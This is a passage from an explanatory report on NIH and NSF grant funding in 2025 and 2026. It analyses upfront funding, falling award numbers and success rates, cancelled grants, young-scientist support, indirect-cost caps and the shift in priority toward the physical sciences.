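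That flexibility also makes deep cuts easier to carry out, so lawmakers who oppose the president's requests have a reason to be wary of it. Upfront funding doesn't stop an agency from cancelling a grant.

### Award numbers at NIH

From June 2025, NIH had to use half of its remaining money for new and renewed project grants to pay for awards in full upfront, according to NIH (2026). If the example agency split all of its new money this way, it would fund 10 grants upfront and 50 year by year, for a total of 60 instead of 100.

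The fall at NIH was smaller but still severe.

| NIH research project grants | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | 51,883 | 55,418 | 62,592 |
| New or renewed awards | 11,052 | 10,265 | 8,161 |
| Success rate | 21.3% | 18.5% | 13.0% |
| Total spending, including older grants | $25.4 billion | $25.7 billion | $26.5 billion |

NIH attributes the lower success rate to fewer awards and more applications. The drop in awards had the larger effect. If the number of applications had stayed at its 2024 level, the 2025 success rate would still have fallen by 3.8 percentage points, to 14.7 percent, compared with the actual fall of 5.5 points.

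NIH thinks upfront funding was probably part of the reason it made fewer awards, and the Congressional Research Service's *NIH Grants Policy Under the Second Trump Administration* reaches the same conclusion. It is unlikely to be the whole reason. NIH's upfront spending on new and renewed project grants rose from an estimated $964 million in 2024 to $2.1 billion in 2025, according to AAMC's *Tracking Two Years of Change in NIH Funding* (2026). The extra $1.1 billion or so would have paid for about 1,700 ordinary grants of average size. NIH made 2,104 fewer awards than in 2024, and upfront funding probably accounts for fewer than 1,700 of those, because the extra money did pay for some grants.

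The effect also depends on how long the grants last. About half of the upfront project grants in 2025 were R21s, which are small exploratory awards of up to two years. Paying for an R21 in full upfront roughly doubles its cost to that year's budget, while doing the same for a five-year R01 multiplies its cost by about five. R01s made up 18 percent of the upfront grants but received 42 percent of the money.

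Congress then limited NIH's upfront funding in 2026 to the 2025 amount. NIH spent an estimated $1.9 billion on upfront funding, slightly less than the year before, and its award numbers recovered. AAMC, which represents medical schools, counts 15,680 new and renewed grants of all types in 2026, 2 percent below 2024, after a 19 percent fall in 2025.

The total number of grants NIH paid fell from roughly 64,000 in 2024 to 58,500 in 2025 and 56,600 in 2026, by AAMC's count. (NIH counts fewer grants in 2024 and 2025 but also shows a drop.) These figures overstate the loss, because a grant that NIH pays in full up front is counted only once, although the laboratory goes on working for years. But some of the drop must come from NIH cancelling grants or funding so few new ones in 2025.

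Success rates for 2026 will depend on how many people applied. If project grants recovered to their 2024 number and applications stayed at the 2025 level, the rate would be about 16 percent, above 13 percent but well below the 21 percent of 2023.

The yearly totals also don't show long delays. By the end of November 2025, after the autumn shutdown, NIH had awarded only about 5 percent of what it normally would have. By the end of March, it had made 54 percent fewer new and renewed grants than in the same period of 2024. It then caught up, awarding $6.6 billion in August alone. A university that expects a grant in January and gets it in August must either pay the laboratory's staff itself for seven months or let them go. AAMC links the disruption to interrupted experiments and clinical trials, staff cuts, and smaller graduate programs.

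### Award numbers at NSF

NSF has not recovered. Wen reports that it was on course to make about 6,100 new awards in fiscal year 2026, the fewest since the early 1980s. That is about 30 percent fewer than in 2025 and 46 percent fewer than the average for 2021 to 2024. Those percentages imply roughly 8,700 awards in 2025 and 11,300 a year from 2021 to 2024. If NSF had funded one application in four during those four years and the number of applications stayed the same, its success rate would have fallen to between 13 and 14 percent.

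The main cause was the money in the central account, and the other was a more drastic version of upfront funding. NSF staff said their managers had barred them from making most awards that pay out year by year. Grant Witness, a nonprofit that tracks changes in research funding, found that NSF was also paying off older grants early, in lump sums.

Paying off old grants uses up money quickly. In the example, the 400 older grants have between one and four years left, so paying them all off would cost $200 million, twice the agency's annual budget. Every $1 million the agency spends on this in the first year means one fewer new grant. It gets some of that money back later, when it no longer owes yearly payments on those grants. For the same reason, NSF's award numbers could rise in 2027 if Congress keeps NSF's budget steady and NSF releases the money it withheld.

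An NSF spokesperson told Nature that the agency was focusing on longer and larger awards, which is what Kratsios and Vought ask for. A longer award may well produce better science from the person who gets it. But unless the budget grows, fewer people will get one, and neither the report nor the memo estimates how many fewer.

### Cancelled grants

In June 2025, NIH employees wrote in a public letter, the Bethesda Declaration, that the agency had terminated 2,100 research grants worth about $9.5 billion since January. NSF cancelled more than 1,500 grants that spring. NIH restored many of its grants after court rulings and agreements with universities.

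A canceled grant's total value overstates what the agency takes back, because it includes money the laboratory has already spent. If an agency cancels a five-year, $2.5 million grant after four years, it takes back at most $500,000. The scientific loss can be much larger. A clinical trial that stops after four years may never produce a usable result, which would waste the first $2 million as well.

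Cancelling grants did not reduce NIH's total spending either, because the agency used its full grant budget in both 2025 and 2026. It could spend any current-year money it recovered in time on other projects, so the cancellations mostly changed which scientists got the money.

### Support for young scientists

Kratsios praises NSF's graduate fellowships and wants more of them, but NSF plans to award 1,500 in 2027, about a quarter fewer than the 2,037 it awarded in 2024. In April 2025 it offered 1,000, then added 500 in June after the cut drew criticism. For the 2026 competition, it stopped accepting applications from second-year doctoral students, many of whom had been waiting to apply until they had some research to show.

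Cobb reports that NSF is putting $47 million into a newer, much smaller program, a pilot that will give more than 250 doctoral students experience in industrial research. That comes to at most about $188,000 per student, which is generous, but the pilot would replace only about half of the fellowships NSF has cut since 2024.

Results at NIH are mixed. The number of early-stage investigators (scientists within ten years of finishing their training who have not yet had a major NIH grant) who won an R01 or its equivalent fell from 1,423 in 2024 to 1,144 in 2025, and their funding rate fell from 26.1 to 18.9 percent. In 2026 the number rose to a record 1,648, which is 44 percent above 2025 but only 39 more than the 1,609 NIH funded in 2022 without the White House plan.

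Scientists who were new to NIH but more than ten years past their training did worst in 2025. Only one in ten applicants in this group succeeded, and the number who won grants fell by a third, from 1,130 to 761, compared with a 23 percent drop among established scientists. The group probably includes people who come to research from medicine or industry, whom Kratsios also wants to attract, but NIH's special help for early-stage investigators doesn't cover it.

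Universities also train students with NIH training grants, which pay a department to support a group of doctoral students or postdocs. The number of training and career development grants fell in 2025 and again in 2026, according to AAMC. A portable fellowship could replace some of that support for an individual student, but it does not pay for the courses and supervision provided under a training grant. AIBS reported in November that the number of graduate students had fallen in 2025.

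### Indirect costs

When NIH gives a university $200,000 for direct costs (a scientist's salary, staff and supplies), it adds a percentage of that amount for indirect costs (the buildings and administration that many projects share). At a rate of 40 percent, the university gets another $80,000, which is 29 percent of the $280,000 total.

Kratsios writes that negotiated overhead rates reach 50 to 60 percent at major institutions and that the effective average at NIH-funded institutions is more than 40 percent. The effective rate is lower because the negotiated rate does not apply to some costs, such as large equipment. He points out that the same universities often accept rates of 10 to 15 percent from private funders. He acknowledges that some of the money pays for legitimate shared infrastructure but thinks much of it supports administrative growth.

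NIH had already tried to act on this view. In February 2025 it announced that it would pay no more than 15 percent for indirect costs on any grant, which it said would save over $4 billion a year. A federal judge blocked the cap, and an appeals court upheld that decision in January 2026. The main obstacle was a clause that Congress has put in NIH's spending laws since 2018 to stop the agency from changing how it pays indirect costs. The Energy Department, NSF and the Defense Department announced 15 percent caps in 2025, and courts blocked those too.

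NIH's savings estimate is plausible. The agency sent universities $25.7 billion for research in 2025. If indirect costs averaged 40 percent of direct costs, about $18.4 billion of that was direct and $7.3 billion indirect. A 15 percent cap would have cut indirect payments by about $4.6 billion, to $2.8 billion. That cut is more than three times what NSF withheld in 2026, so a cap would probably reduce university funding more than any of the new funding methods would.

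Scientists would not necessarily lose if NIH spent the savings on more research. At an indirect cost rate of 15 percent, the same $25.7 billion would cover $22.3 billion of direct costs, over a fifth more than now. But universities would still have to heat the laboratories, and they might charge the scientists for that or close some of the buildings.

University associations reply that indirect cost payments cover things a laboratory could not sensibly buy for itself, such as electricity, hazardous waste disposal, animal care, data storage, and the staff who check safety and account for federal money. They also say the comparison with private funders is misleading. Foundations often let scientists charge rent or administrative help as a direct cost, while the government usually does not, so a foundation's 15 percent has fewer expenses to cover. Universities can accept a low rate on a small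 foundation grant partly because federal grants help pay to run their buildings.

A 1991 federal rule strengthens their case by limiting the administrative part of a university's rate to 26 percent of direct costs. At a university with a 56 percent rate, at least 30 points must therefore be for facilities. If administration costs more than the limit allows, the university has to pay the difference from other funds. There may be waste within the 26 points, but the limit makes it hard to blame high rates mainly on administrative growth. Some of the administration also exists to meet the 270 federal requirements that Kratsios complains about.

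In his report, Kratsios asks the government to rein in indirect costs and spend the savings on scientific infrastructure, but he gives no target rate. He and Vought don't mention indirect costs in their memo. For 2027, the Senate committee wants agencies to keep using the rates that universities negotiated for 2024. Stand Up for Science Foundation thinks this would make it difficult for OMB to impose lower rates under its proposed grant rule.

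In 2025 a group of university associations proposed a compromise called the FAIR model, which would replace the single percentage with an itemized account of what each project uses. This would answer the complaint that nobody can see where the money goes, but it could create more paperwork.

### Money for companies and independent laboratories

At NSF, money has already moved away from the directorates that fund most university research. Its main research account was $7.18 billion in both 2024 and 2026. Within that account, funding for TIP, the technology directorate that runs X-Labs, grew by 46 percent, from $618 million to $901 million (Widder, 2026, *IMHO*). The six older research directorates lost $860 million, or 16 percent.

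TIP's growth accounts for only a third of that loss. Most of the rest went to NSF's cross-agency activities, operations and polar programs. Critics of X-Labs were right that the older directorates would shrink, but X-Labs is too small to have been the main reason. It could, however, take nearly 4 percent of the $3.96 billion the president requested for 2027.

About 80 percent of NSF's money goes to colleges and universities, while 41 percent of TIP's 2025 budget went to small businesses, as the law required. The law sets the small-business amount as a percentage of NSF's total outside research spending, so it should stay about the same as TIP grows, and its share of TIP's budget should fall. Universities can compete for much of the rest, including as partners in X-Labs, but they no longer get it almost automatically.

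In May, *Top U.S. science funder slows research grants to universities* (Garisto, 2026) reported that NSF might be limiting grants to certain universities, and that it wasn't clear why. If NSF is doing this, a university's losses could depend on its relations with Washington as well as on the quality of its applications.

### Physical sciences first

Kratsios and Vought write that much of the growth in civilian research spending has gone to the life sciences. They want agencies to raise the amount and share of money for the physical sciences, computer science, mathematics and engineering, within whatever budget the White House allows.

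The plan also asks agencies to favor foundational work in "the biological sciences over the life sciences", treating the life sciences as the broader category. Its list of favored subjects includes genetics, neuroscience, microbiology and the study of cells and molecules, but does not mention ecology, epidemiology or clinical research. A geneticist at a medical school could therefore do well under the plan while a colleague who studies how to prevent heart attacks does worse.

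The favored fields have not gained much at NSF so far. Widder finds that engineering lost 17 percent of its budget between 2024 and 2026, compared with 40 percent for the social sciences, 27 percent for biology and 22 percent for the geosciences. Congress had said that no directorate should fall more than 5 percent below its 2024 level, but all six older ones did, including those for computing and for mathematics and the physical sciences. Zhang (2026), in *Astronomy, Materials Science Awards Plummet at NSF*, reports that new awards fell sharply in astronomy and materials science and less sharply in physics. Kratsios and Vought name materials science as one of their priorities.

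The social sciences fared far worse. By 19 August, NSF's social science directorate had made 84 new awards, about 11 percent of its usual number, mostly in areas such as AI, cognitive neuroscience and decision-making, according to Wen. Sociology, archaeology, political science, economics and geography had received none. The Senate committee has rejected the president's plan to close the directorate, and the House bill doesn't address it, but NSF had nearly stopped the directorate's new grants before Congress decided.

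A substantial shift toward the physical sciences would require Congress to move money between agencies, because NIH cannot simply switch to funding physics. Moving 5 percent of NIH's research budget, or $2.2 billion, to NSF would increase NSF's research budget by about a third.

The effect on universities would depend on which agency received the money. In 2025, 58 percent of NIH's research spending went to universities, compared with 79 percent of NSF's and 6 percent of the Energy Department's, which mostly funds companies and its own national laboratories. If those shares held, moving $1 billion from NIH to NSF would give universities about $210 million more, while moving it to the Energy Department would give them about $520 million less. In either case, medical schools would probably lose money, and any gains would go mainly to universities with strong physics and engineering departments.
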